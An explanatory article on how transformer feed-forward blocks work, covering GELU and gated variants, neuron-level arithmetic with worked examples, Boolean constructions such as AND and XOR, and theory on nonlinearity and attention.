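# How transformer feed-forward blocks detect features: up-projection, GELU and down-projection

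## What the feed-forward block computes, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), multiplies a vector by a matrix that makes it wider, applies a nonlinear function to every number in the widened vector, and multiplies the result by another matrix that restores the original width. In the classic design, the feed-forward blocks hold two thirds of the parameters in the layers.

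Researchers who study the insides of trained models often describe the block as a bank of feature detectors. In this description, each number in the widened vector measures how strongly some pattern is present, and the narrowing matrix turns each measurement into a contribution to what the model does next. People disagree about how well this description fits real models, but not about the arithmetic, which is short enough to do by hand.

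### The residual stream

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of d numbers for each one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, a translation model with d set to 512. In large models, d is in the thousands or tens of thousands.

From then on, every block adds its output to the vector at each position, and the running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself; blocks read from it and add to it, and whatever a block adds stays there unless a later block cancels it. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the total number of hidden coordinates in the blocks that use it. Halfway up a 50-layer model, by the paper's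 count, the layers below contain 100 times as many hidden coordinates as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers above.

Each block reads a normalized copy of the stream. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the vector's mean from every coordinate and divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. Vaswani and colleagues applied normalization after adding a block's output to the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that modern models consistently apply it before each block. This doesn't rescale the stream itself, which can grow as blocks add to it. If every number in the stream vector doubles, the normalized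 copy stays the same, so the block adds the same vector as before, but that vector is half as large relative to the stream.

### One vector through the block

The block's input is the normalized vector x, a row of d numbers. The up-projection U is a d × m matrix of learned weights, where m is the hidden width. Multiplying x by U gives m numbers, and adding a learned bias to each gives the m pre-activations. In the first transformer, m was 2,048, four times d, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives four as the typical ratio.

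Next comes the nonlinear function, which the block applies to each pre-activation separately. Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smoother relative. The results are the activations. The down-projection D, with m rows and d columns, turns them back into d numbers, another learned bias goes on top, and the block adds the total to the stream:

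FFN(x) = GELU(xU + b)D + c

new stream = old stream + FFN(x)

Here b and c are the biases. Many recent models leave both out, including Llama, PaLM and OLMo.

The feed-forward block processes each position's vector independently. Within a layer, it uses the same U and D at every position, but different layers have different matrices. At the word "bank", the block can respond to "river bank" only if an attention block has already copied something about "river" into the stream at "bank". Likewise, when a hidden coordinate seems to respond to a phrase or a topic, attention has already moved the relevant information into that position's vector.

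### The block as a sum over neurons

A neuron, in this setting, is one of the m hidden coordinates together with the weights on either side of it. Column i of U holds the neuron's input weights, and the name for that column here is the reader, rᵢ. Row i of D holds its output weights, the writer, wᵢ. Both are vectors of d numbers, so both are directions in the same space as the stream. Written out neuron by neuron, the matrix formula becomes

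FFN(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ + c, with aᵢ = GELU(x·rᵢ + bᵢ)

The dot product x·rᵢ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It is large when x points the same way as the reader rᵢ, near zero when the two are close to perpendicular, and negative when the angle between them exceeds 90°. Since normalization has fixed the length of x (at √d, before the learned scale and shift), the dot product depends almost entirely on the direction of x. An ordinary neuron is a detector in the sense that it responds to one direction in its input, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) puts it. It then adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream. The key-value memory account uses the same equation, with "key" for the reader and "value" for the writer.

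The direction a neuron writes can be quite different from the one it reads, or even its opposite. The bias sets how strong the match must be. With a bias of −2, the dot product must exceed 2 before the pre-activation turns positive. In models without biases, LayerNorm's learned shift can serve the same purpose because it adds a constant to each neuron's dot product. RMSNorm has no learned shift, so it cannot replace the bias in this way.

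### Why single coordinates might mean something

Any product of two matrices can be split into a sum over neurons like this, and in a purely linear network the split would be arbitrary. If the block computed only xUD, we could replace U with UO and D with O⁻¹D, where O is any rotation matrix. The hidden coordinates would change, but the output would be the same for every x because O and O⁻¹ cancel. It would make no sense to ask what hidden coordinate 7 responds to, since infinitely many equivalent networks have a different coordinate 7.

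An elementwise function between the two projections prevents a rotation of the hidden values from cancelling out. For example, ReLU turns the hidden values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotation also fails to cancel with GELU, though the numbers are less round. Reordering the neurons can still be undone, but it only changes their labels.

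When the architecture singles out a set of coordinate axes in this way, researchers call the axes a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron represents, and it may encourage features (properties of the input that the model represents) to line up with neurons. However, features can still lie along directions that mix many neurons, and they often do in the small networks trained for that paper.

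The residual stream should have no privileged basis, because every block reads it and writes to it through full matrices that could absorb a rotation. In trained models, however, certain stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, counted 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 stream dimensions. The outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike. They then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the inside of the layers. These models performed as well as the originals, but their streams had no outliers. This suggests that the outliers come from training, and the provisional explanation is Adam, the standard optimizer, which rescales the update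 to each weight separately. The stream's axes therefore do get some special treatment, but unintentionally, unlike the feed-forward block's hidden axes, which are special by design.

### Counting parameters

With m = 4d, the up-projection has d × 4d = 4d² weights and the down-projection has the same number, for a total of 8d². Attention in the classic design has four matrices of d² weights each, for queries, keys, values and output, for a total of 4d². A layer therefore has about 12d² weights, two thirds of them in the feed-forward block. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this 12d² figure to estimate model size. At the original width of 512, each layer has 2,097,152 feed-forward weights and 1,048,576 attention weights. Biases add only 2,560 to the feed-forward count, so estimates usually omit them.

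The factor of four is not essential. Kaplan and colleagues varied the hidden width, the depth and the number of attention heads while holding the total parameter count fixed, and the loss changed by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. The two-thirds share applies only to the classic design. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share key and value weights. This reduces the number of attention parameters, so the feed-forward block has an even larger share of the total.

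### GELU as a soft gate

GELU stands for Gaussian error linear unit. For a single pre-activation z,

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution comes out below z. The function multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input itself. Strongly positive inputs pass almost unchanged, strongly negative ones almost vanish, and an input near zero passes at about half strength.

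Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, arrived at the formula through dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero. Ordinary dropout pays no attention to a neuron's value. They let the value decide the odds: multiply z by a random mask that equals 1 with probability Φ(z) and 0 otherwise (a Bernoulli variable, in the language of statistics). Larger inputs then have a better chance of surviving. The average output over many draws of the mask is

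Φ(z) · z + (1 − Φ(z)) · 0 = z · Φ(z)

and GELU uses that average in place of the coin flip. They picked the normal distribution because the inputs to neurons tend to be roughly normal. The random version turned out to work by itself, too: they trained competitive networks for handwritten digits and for speech with the mask and no other nonlinearity. In their comparisons GELU beat ReLU by modest margins, for example a median error of 20.74% against 21.77% on the image benchmark CIFAR-100. None of those networks was a transformer, since the transformer did not exist yet.

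Rossi (2026), in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, interprets GELU in a way that is closer to the idea of a detector, but one with a random threshold. Suppose a neuron passes on its input z only when z exceeds a threshold drawn from the standard normal distribution. Its expected output is again z · Φ(z). If the threshold is fixed at zero, the same rule gives ReLU. If it is drawn from a logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails, the expected output is SiLU, often called Swish.

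| Pre-activation z | Share passed, Φ(z) | GELU(z) | ReLU(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 |
| −0.75 | 0.23 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 2 |

As z decreases from 0, GELU falls from 0 to its minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75, then climbs back toward zero without reaching it. Its slope is Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ(z) is the bell curve's height at z. When z is below about −0.75, the second term is negative and outweighs the first, so the slope is negative. For positive z, the same term can make GELU slightly steeper than ReLU. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) calculates a maximum slope of about 1.129 at z = √2. Computing Φ exactly is slow, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also supplied approximations. The simplest is z · σ(1.702z), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function; the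 more accurate one, which they used in all their experiments, is 0.5z(1 + tanh[√(2/π)(z + 0.044715z³)]).

The gate's softness depends on the weights. Multiplying a neuron's reader and bias by 10 and dividing its writer by 10 doesn't change what a ReLU neuron does, but it makes a GELU neuron behave nearly like a ReLU neuron, because its pre-activations now fall far from zero, where the two functions almost agree. Training can therefore sharpen a neuron's threshold, but whether it does has to be measured. Rossi measured pre-activations in small image classifiers that use a close relative of GELU whose soft zone ends abruptly at ±1.25. About 89% fell inside the soft zone and only 2% above it. Large language models may behave differently.

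### "Silent" neurons still write

With ReLU, a neuron whose pattern is absent has an activation of exactly zero and adds nothing to the residual stream. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that GELU's output is strictly negative for every negative input, so with GELU the same neuron still adds a small negative multiple of its down-projection vector.

*AdaLog* (2024), a method for compressing vision transformers, reports that most GELU activations in those models fall between −0.17 and 0. Each of these neurons contributes very little to the output, but there are thousands of them. If 2,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and their down-projection vectors have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, their contributions add up to a vector of length about 4.5. This is more than twice as long as the contribution of a single neuron with an activation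 of 2. Part of the total is the same for every input and acts like an extra bias, while the rest varies with the input.

There is some evidence that GELU's small negative values matter in practice. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) tested BERT with its activations rounded to 8-bit integers. When the integers cover the range from −50 to 50, neighboring levels are about 0.4 apart, and every negative GELU value rounds to zero. Clipping activations at 10 shrinks the gap to about 0.08, so negative values can round to two levels below zero. The clipped model scored 0.46 points higher in F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) than the model using the best earlier method of choosing the range. This result is only suggestive, because clipping also made the positive values five times more precise, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

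### Gated blocks

Most recent models use a variant of the block with an extra matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, defined the versions that caught on, and reported better language modeling from them. Alongside U, a gated block has a gate matrix G of the same shape. It computes xG and xU, passes xG through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate (⊙ stands for that product) before the down-projection:

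GEGLU: FFN(x) = (GELU(xG) ⊙ xU)D

SwiGLU: FFN(x) = (SiLU(xG) ⊙ xU)D

SiLU(z) is z · σ(z). It has the same general shape as GELU, with a deeper dip of about −0.28.

The word "gate" causes confusion here because GELU is already a kind of gate. An ordinary GELU neuron computes one dot product, z, and multiplies it by Φ(z), so z is both the signal and what determines how much of the signal gets through. A GEGLU neuron computes two dot products with separate readers, gᵢ (column i of G) and rᵢ. It applies GELU to the first and multiplies the result by the second, so its activation is GELU(x·gᵢ) · (x·rᵢ).

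An ordinary GELU activation never falls below −0.17, but a GEGLU activation can be large and negative. With a gate reading of 2 and a plain reading of −3, the activation is 1.95 × (−3), or about −5.9, so the neuron adds about −5.9 times its writer vector to the block's output. A negative gate reading also doesn't guarantee a small activation. A gate reading of −1 would give an ordinary neuron an activation of −0.16, but in a GEGLU neuron with a plain reading of 10, it gives −1.6. A GEGLU neuron can't be described by a single direction, because its response depends on two directions and on the sign of the reading along each.

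The third matrix adds parameters, and designers usually compensate by reducing m. Shazeer's baseline had d = 768 and m = 3,072. He cut m to 2,048 for the gated versions, so both designs have 4,718,592 feed-forward weights per block. In general, multiplying m by two thirds turns 4d into 8d/3, the ratio that *RD-ViT* (2026) calls the SwiGLU convention. Designers round this ratio freely, and the SwiGLU models in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) have m between about 2.6 and 2.9 times d. The smallest has d = 1,024 and m = 2,816. A gated model therefore has about a third fewer neurons per layer than a classic model of the same size, and each neuron has 50% more weights.

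SwiGLU is now the most common choice, and *Prox* (2026) names Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. Gemma 3 uses GEGLU. Raschka observes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that, apart from this swap and some changes to attention, recent open models are structurally close to GPT-2. Some of them also replace the single block in a layer with a set of blocks called experts, and Raschka notes that each token activates only a few of these. Papers differ in which matrix they call the gate. *Prox* applies SiLU to the output of the "gate" matrix, while *RD-ViT* applies it to the output of the "up" matrix and calls the other one the gate. The function is the same in both cases.

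### A block small enough to do by hand

This example uses a stream with two dimensions and an ordinary GELU block with three neurons. The stream vector at some position is (2.8, 0.4). Its root mean square is √((7.84 + 0.16)/2) = 2, so RMSNorm, with its learned scale set to 1, gives x = (1.4, 0.2). The output bias c is zero, and the table lists the remaining values.

| Neuron | Reader | Bias | Pre-activation | Activation | Writer | Contribution |
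|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 1.954 | (1, 0) | (1.954, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | 0 | −1 | −0.159 | (0, 2) | (0, −0.317) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | −2 | 1 | 0.841 | (−1, 1) | (−0.841, 0.841) |

For neuron 1, the pre-activation is 1.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 2. For neuron 3, the dot product is 1.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 3, and adding the bias of −2 gives a pre-activation of 1. Adding the neurons' contributions to the output gives (1.113, 0.524). The block adds this to the un-normalized stream vector, which changes from (2.8, 0.4) to (3.913, 0.924).

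Neurons 1 and 3 partly cancel in the first coordinate. This is common, and later blocks cannot separate the two contributions because the stream receives only their sum. Neuron 2 is "silent" but still lowers the second coordinate by 0.317. With ReLU in place of GELU, the activations would be 2, 0 and 1, and the block would output (1, 1). With no nonlinear function, neuron 2's activation would be −1, and the block would output (1, −1).

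Reversing the stream vector to (−2.8, −0.4) changes the pre-activations to −2, 1 and −5. GELU turns these into −0.046, 0.841 and practically zero, and the block writes (−0.046, 1.683). Neuron 2, which contributed little before, now supplies nearly everything the block adds.

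## Theory: what a nonlinearity between two linear maps makes possible

Without a nonlinear function between the two projections, the block's formula multiplies out:

(xU + b)D + c = x(UD) + (bD + c)

UD is a d × d matrix and bD + c is a vector, so the two projections together are equivalent to one affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. In the three-neuron example above, UD has rows (−1, 0) and (2, 5), and the constant is (2, −2). The map sends x = (1.4, 0.2) to (1, −1), the same output the three neurons gave without GELU.

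Without the nonlinearity, 262,144 weights could do everything that the 2,097,152 weights in the two projections do at the original width of 512. Neither a larger hidden width nor stacking several such blocks would help, because composing affine maps gives another affine map. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe a network without activation functions as a deep linear classifier.

### What an affine map can't compute

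Suppose the stream represents two features as directions, and let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Any affine reading of the stream then has the form f(x₁, x₂) = αx₁ + βx₂ + γ, which means that

f(0,0) + f(1,1) = α + β + 2γ = f(0,1) + f(1,0)

Any affine map f of two binary features satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0). XOR is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise, which would make the left side 0 and the right side 2, so no affine map computes it. Applying a threshold t to the output of f doesn't help. If f were below t at (0,0) and (1,1) and above t at the other two points, the left side would be less than 2t and the right side more than 2t, so they couldn't be equal.

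AND is easier. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2 when both features are present and at most 1 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the two cases. But an affine map can't output AND as a clean 0 or 1, because that would need 1 on the left of the equation and 0 on the right. The four errors must add to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. The map (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4 reaches this limit, with values −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75.

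*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines two grades of linear representation. A feature is linearly separable if some linear readout is higher for every input with the feature than for every input without it. It is ε-linearly represented if some linear readout is always within ε of 1 when the feature is present and within ε of 0 when it is absent. In the block's input, the AND of two stored features is linearly separable, but it is ε-linearly represented only if ε is greater than 0.25.

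### Why later layers need the clean value

Suppose a neuron in a later layer should respond when x₁ and x₂ are both present, or when x₃ and x₄ are both present. If the stream holds only the four separate features, the neuron might read their sum. The sum is 2 for a complete pair, but it is also 2 when only x₁ and x₃ are present. Other weights don't solve the problem, since every affine f satisfies

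f(1,1,0,0) + f(0,0,1,1) = f(1,0,1,0) + f(0,1,0,1)

and the neuron should respond to both inputs on the left and neither on the right. If an earlier block has already written the two ANDs as clean values, the neuron only has to add them and compare the result with 0.5.

Readings that vary in strength cause a similar problem. If a feature reads anywhere from 1 to 10 when present and 0 when absent, one strong feature can contribute more than two weak ones, so the sum doesn't show whether both are present. Two ReLU neurons can clean up such a reading by computing ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as z does and then stays at 1. This works only if there is a gap between "absent" and "present" readings, and the gap between linearly separable classes can be arbitrarily small. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of linearly separable features, no feed-forward block can make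 their AND or OR linearly separable. Features with clean values don't have this problem, so each block can use the results of blocks in earlier layers.

### Building AND and XOR with ReLU

One ReLU neuron is enough for a clean AND. Its reader gives both features a weight of 1 and its bias is −1, so its activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The pre-activation is −1, 0, 0 or 1, and ReLU turns these into 0, 0, 0 and 1. XOR then follows from

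XOR = x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The residual stream already carries x₁ and x₂, so the block doesn't have to compute their sum. If the neuron writes AND along a third direction, a linear readout in a later layer with weights 1, 1 and −2 on the three directions computes XOR.

XOR is a non-linear feature in this setting, meaning that it isn't a linear function of the block's input but later blocks can read it linearly. The only neuron involved responds to AND, so someone searching the block for an XOR neuron would not find one.

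Another way to compute XOR is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which uses two neurons with the same down-projection vector and adds nothing from the residual stream. One neuron responds to the first feature without the second, and the other responds to the second without the first. These neurons detect different things from those in the previous construction, but the result that can be read out is the same, so knowing what a block computes isn't enough to determine what its neurons detect.

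Hänni and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Marks that linear probes (classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors) can read XORs of arbitrary pairs of concepts in language models. Some nonlinearity must have produced these XORs, but the models may not use them. Hänni and colleagues prove that even random weights can make the ANDs of many feature pairs readable at once, and the XOR of two features is a linear combination of the features and their AND.

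### The same detectors with GELU

Multiplying a GELU neuron's reader and bias by k and dividing its writer by k replaces GELU(z) with GELU(kz)/k, which gets closer to ReLU(z) as k grows. The table shows the XOR formula with ReLU and with two values of k. These calculations leave out normalization, which would rescale x₁ and x₂ by a factor that depends on the rest of the stream.

| x₁, x₂ | Pre-activation (k = 1) | XOR with ReLU | XOR with GELU, k = 1 | XOR with GELU, k = 4 |
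|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.00006 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.00006 |

At k = 4 the result is nearly exact. At k = 1 the error is much larger, but the column still contains only two values, so a later layer can recover XOR exactly by subtracting 0.317 and dividing by 0.683.

A function of two bits has four values, and it is affine exactly when they satisfy the equation above, with equal sums at the two pairs of opposite corners. Combining the affine functions linearly with any one function that breaks the equation gives every function of two bits. The GELU neuron breaks it at k = 1, where its activations at one pair of opposite corners, −0.159 and 0.841, sum to 0.683, while those at the other pair sum to 0. One such neuron, together with the features already in the stream, therefore gives all 16 Boolean functions of two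 bits.

The sharpness of the bend matters more when the inputs are imprecise, because a soft bend lets through more of the noise. Suppose x₁ is 1 and x₂ should be 0 but is 0.2 because of interference from other features. The ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 then outputs 0.2 when the AND should be 0. Changing the bias to −1.5 and doubling the output weight gives 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), which stays at zero until the sum passes 1.5 and still equals 1 when both features are fully present. Replacing ReLU with GELU here gives an output of −0.23 at k = 1 and about −0.001 at k = 10 for the same noisy input.

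### Multiplying with four neurons

AND is also a product: for bits, x₁x₂ is 1 only when both are 1. Products make sense for graded features too, where "how strongly are both present?" has more than two answers. GELU can approximate them because it is curved near zero. Adding two GELU neurons with opposite readers cancels the linear part and leaves

GELU(z) + GELU(−z) = z(2Φ(z) − 1) ≈ √(2/π) · z²

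for small z. Two such pairs give the squares of x + y and x − y, and the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

turns squares into a product. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, use this idea to multiply two numbers with four neurons and any smooth nonlinear function. With GELU, the formula is

xy ≈ [GELU(x + y) + GELU(−x − y) − GELU(x − y) − GELU(−x + y)] / (4√(2/π))

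For x = 0.3 and y = 0.2, the four activations are 0.346, −0.154, 0.054 and −0.046. Adding them with the signs in the formula gives 0.1835, and dividing by 3.19 gives 0.0575. The true product is 0.06.

Shrinking the readers by a factor of 10 and enlarging the writers by a factor of 100 brings the result to 0.05997. Accuracy improves because the pre-activations stay in the region where GELU is close to a parabola. The drawback is that the result now depends on small differences between activations, multiplied by large weights. Lin and colleagues note that training can't reach arbitrarily large weights, though scaling by about 10 already works reasonably well.

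Each of the four neurons responds mostly to a sum or difference of x and y, and none detects their conjunction. The product appears only when the down-projection combines their outputs. Someone who studied the neurons one at a time could describe each accurately and still miss that together they compute a product.

ReLU has no curvature away from its corner, so the same four-neuron arrangement computes a different function. ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) is the absolute value of z, and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/2 equals the smaller of x and y when both are positive. For 0.3 and 0.2 this gives 0.2, which is reasonable as a graded AND but far from the product, 0.06. Approximating the product better takes more ReLU neurons. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a ReLU network can approximate multiplication on the square [−1, 1]² to any accuracy, and its size needs to grow only logarithmically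 as the allowed error shrinks. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested that GELU's curvature may make complicated functions easier to approximate, but they did not prove this.

The block can compute linear functions despite the nonlinearity. GELU(z) − GELU(−z) equals z exactly, so a pair of neurons can pass a number through unchanged.

### Gated neurons multiply directly

A gated neuron multiplies two values computed from its input. The simplest version is the bilinear neuron, which Shazeer also tested. It multiplies two dot products, (x·gᵢ)(x·rᵢ), and applies no other nonlinear function. If gᵢ picks out the first feature and rᵢ picks out the second, the activation is the exact product of the two features.

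With GEGLU, a neuron whose gate reads x₁ and whose plain reader reads x₂ has an activation of GELU(x₁) · x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are bits, this is 0.841 when both are 1 and exactly 0 otherwise. Scaling the writer by 1.19 then gives a clean AND without a bias. An ordinary GELU neuron at k = 1 needs both a bias and a correction from the stream to compute AND.

For graded features, one GEGLU neuron gives xyΦ(x), only part of the product xy. A second neuron with the signs of both readers reversed gives xyΦ(−x). Since Φ(x) + Φ(−x) = 1, the two add up to exactly xy. With x = 0.3 and y = 0.2, the neurons contribute about 0.037 and 0.023 to the product of 0.06. SwiGLU neurons can do this too, because the logistic function has the same symmetry.

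Two negative readings make a positive product, so a bilinear neuron with readings of −2 and −3 has an activation of 6, as if both features were strongly present. The GELU inside the gate helps with this problem. With the same readings and the −2 on the gate, a GEGLU neuron has an activation of only 0.14. It still doesn't compute a pure conjunction, because its activation can also be large and negative, as in the earlier example.

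A trained model can perform quite well with multiplication as the only nonlinearity in its feed-forward blocks. In Shazeer's comparison at equal parameter counts, the bilinear version reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.648, against 1.679 for ordinary GELU and 1.633 for GEGLU. This fits the idea that products are useful to language models, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success of these designs to "divine benevolence."

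### What universal approximation guarantees

A feed-forward block has one hidden layer, so the classic universal approximation theorems apply to it. With enough neurons and almost any common activation function, one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Bilinear neurons are an exception, because the output of a single block is then a polynomial of degree at most two, however many neurons it has.

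When the inputs are bits, the proof is short. For an input pattern with j ones, a ReLU neuron can have a weight of 1 on the bits that should be on, −1 on the bits that should be off, and a bias of −(j − 1). Its activation is then 1 on that pattern and 0 on every other. If the block has one such neuron per pattern, and each neuron's output weights are set to the function's value on its pattern, the block is a lookup table. This is the detector picture in its purest form, since each neuron detects one pattern and produces the output for it.

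Such a table quickly becomes too large. It needs 2ⁿ neurons for n bits, so 11 binary features would use up all 2,048 neurons in a block of the original transformer. Cleverer constructions need fewer neurons for particular functions, but they can't do this for all functions. Lin and colleagues point out that there are 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions of n bits, so specifying an arbitrary one takes at least 2ⁿ bits of information. Above about 260 inputs, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe. Networks of practical size can work only because the functions people care about are a tiny and unusually simple fraction of all functions.

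Depth can reduce the number of neurons needed. Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying n continuous variables in a single hidden layer takes at least 2ⁿ neurons, or 256 for eight variables. Multiplying the eight in pairs over three layers takes seven multiplications of four neurons each, or 28 neurons in total. If the eight variables are clean bits, each exactly 0 or 1, their product is an eight-way AND, which one neuron can compute: ReLU(x₁ + … + x₈ − 7). Needing fewer neurons is therefore another benefit of having earlier layers produce clean values.

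Even when a small enough network exists, training may not find it. Lin and colleagues distinguish expressibility, efficiency and learnability, and the universal approximation theorems cover only expressibility. These theorems therefore can't establish that trained blocks contain AND neurons, lookup tables or any other construction in this section.

### Attention is nonlinear too

A transformer without feed-forward nonlinearities would still be nonlinear, because attention is itself nonlinear. An attention head gives each position a weighted average of linearly transformed vectors from the positions it can attend to. Softmax computes the weights from input-dependent scores by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

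*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) shows where attention's nonlinearity is limited. An attention head is linear if its attention weights are fixed, which they must be when there is only one token to attend to, since that token gets a weight of 1 whatever its score. A whole stack of attention layers then applies a linear map, apart from one number per layer that normalization divides by. This is always true for the first token in models where positions attend only to themselves and earlier positions.

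Those normalization factors make a small difference. If x₁ and x₂ are the only coordinates in the stream, RMSNorm changes the sums 0, 1, 1 and 2 into 0, 1.41, 1.41 and 2, which no longer satisfy the affine equation. In a stream with thousands of coordinates, two features of ordinary size barely change the factor.

Attention can do much more when it has a second token to attend to. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that one attention head can reproduce one SiLU neuron. The position attends only to itself, with a score of 0, and to a bias token, with a score of −z, where z is the neuron's pre-activation. Softmax then gives the position itself a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is σ(z). If the head copies z times the writer from the position and nothing from the bias token, its output is zσ(z) times the writer, which is exactly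 what the SiLU neuron would add. A rescaled SiLU stays within 0.0203 of GELU, so one head can also closely approximate a GELU neuron.

Replacing GPT-3's feed-forward blocks with this construction would add 49,152 attention heads to each layer, which currently has 96, though the new heads would be much smaller. The construction also needs an unusual rule about which tokens each head may attend to. Huben and Morris show how to build the rule into the weights instead, but they estimate that this would require adding about 1.6 billion to some attention scores in GPT-2.

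Other proofs use attention more efficiently. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places evenly spaced anchor values along an interval and uses softmax to select the one nearest to the desired output. With enough anchors, this imitates a clipped ReLU, and two attention layers with linear maps can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a bounded region. *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) shows that one single-head layer with an attached linear map is enough. The feed-forward block is therefore not the only possible source of non-linear features. Like the classic theorems, these don't show that the networks would be small or that training would find them.

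### Rank collapse and what the block adds

Another argument for the feed-forward block is that attention layers on their own make token vectors more alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied stacks of attention layers with no feed-forward blocks and no residual connections. Each layer replaces every vector with a weighted average, which makes the vectors more similar. Their attention weights then become more similar too, which strengthens the next round of averaging. Eventually all positions hold the same vector, and the matrix of token vectors has rank 1.

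The convergence is very fast. According to the theorem, the distance from identical vectors after one layer is at most a constant times the cube of the distance before it. If the constant is 1 and the distance starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three.

Dong and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks slow this collapse, but that residual connections matter much more because they carry each token's original vector past the averaging. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) argues that residual connections generically prevent collapse by themselves, leaving non-linear features as the block's necessary contribution. Exact rank is a weak measure here, because a matrix can have full rank even when its rows are almost identical. Ndubuaku and colleagues provide better evidence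 from training. In 20-layer attention-only models with residual connections, they measured effective rank, which accounts for how evenly the vectors spread over the available directions. The lowest value in any layer was 173 out of a possible 512, far from collapse.

Cirrincione's claim that no stack of attention layers can produce the block's feature directions is too strong. The proof shows that attention is approximately linear for very small changes to its input, but so is every smooth function, including a GELU block. Huben and Morris's construction is a direct counterexample to the claim. Elsewhere Cirrincione makes the more defensible claim that attention can't generate these non-linear features as efficiently.

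The nonlinearity can even reduce the rank of the block's response to small changes in its input. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) examines this effect at the start of training. With ReLU, about half the neurons are off for any given input, and changes can pass only through the rest. If the hidden width equals d, about half the d input directions get through. At a hidden width of 2d or more, enough neurons remain active to cover all d directions. This is one reason to widen the vector before applying the nonlinearity, and the usual width of 4d is well above 2d. The results describe untrained networks, so they don't show how much of this margin trained blocks need.

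The nonlinear function also doesn't have to be in a separate block. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) put a GELU inside the attention module of an image model and compared this model with an otherwise identical one without it. The GELU helped preserve the rank of the token representations, much as a feed-forward block does.

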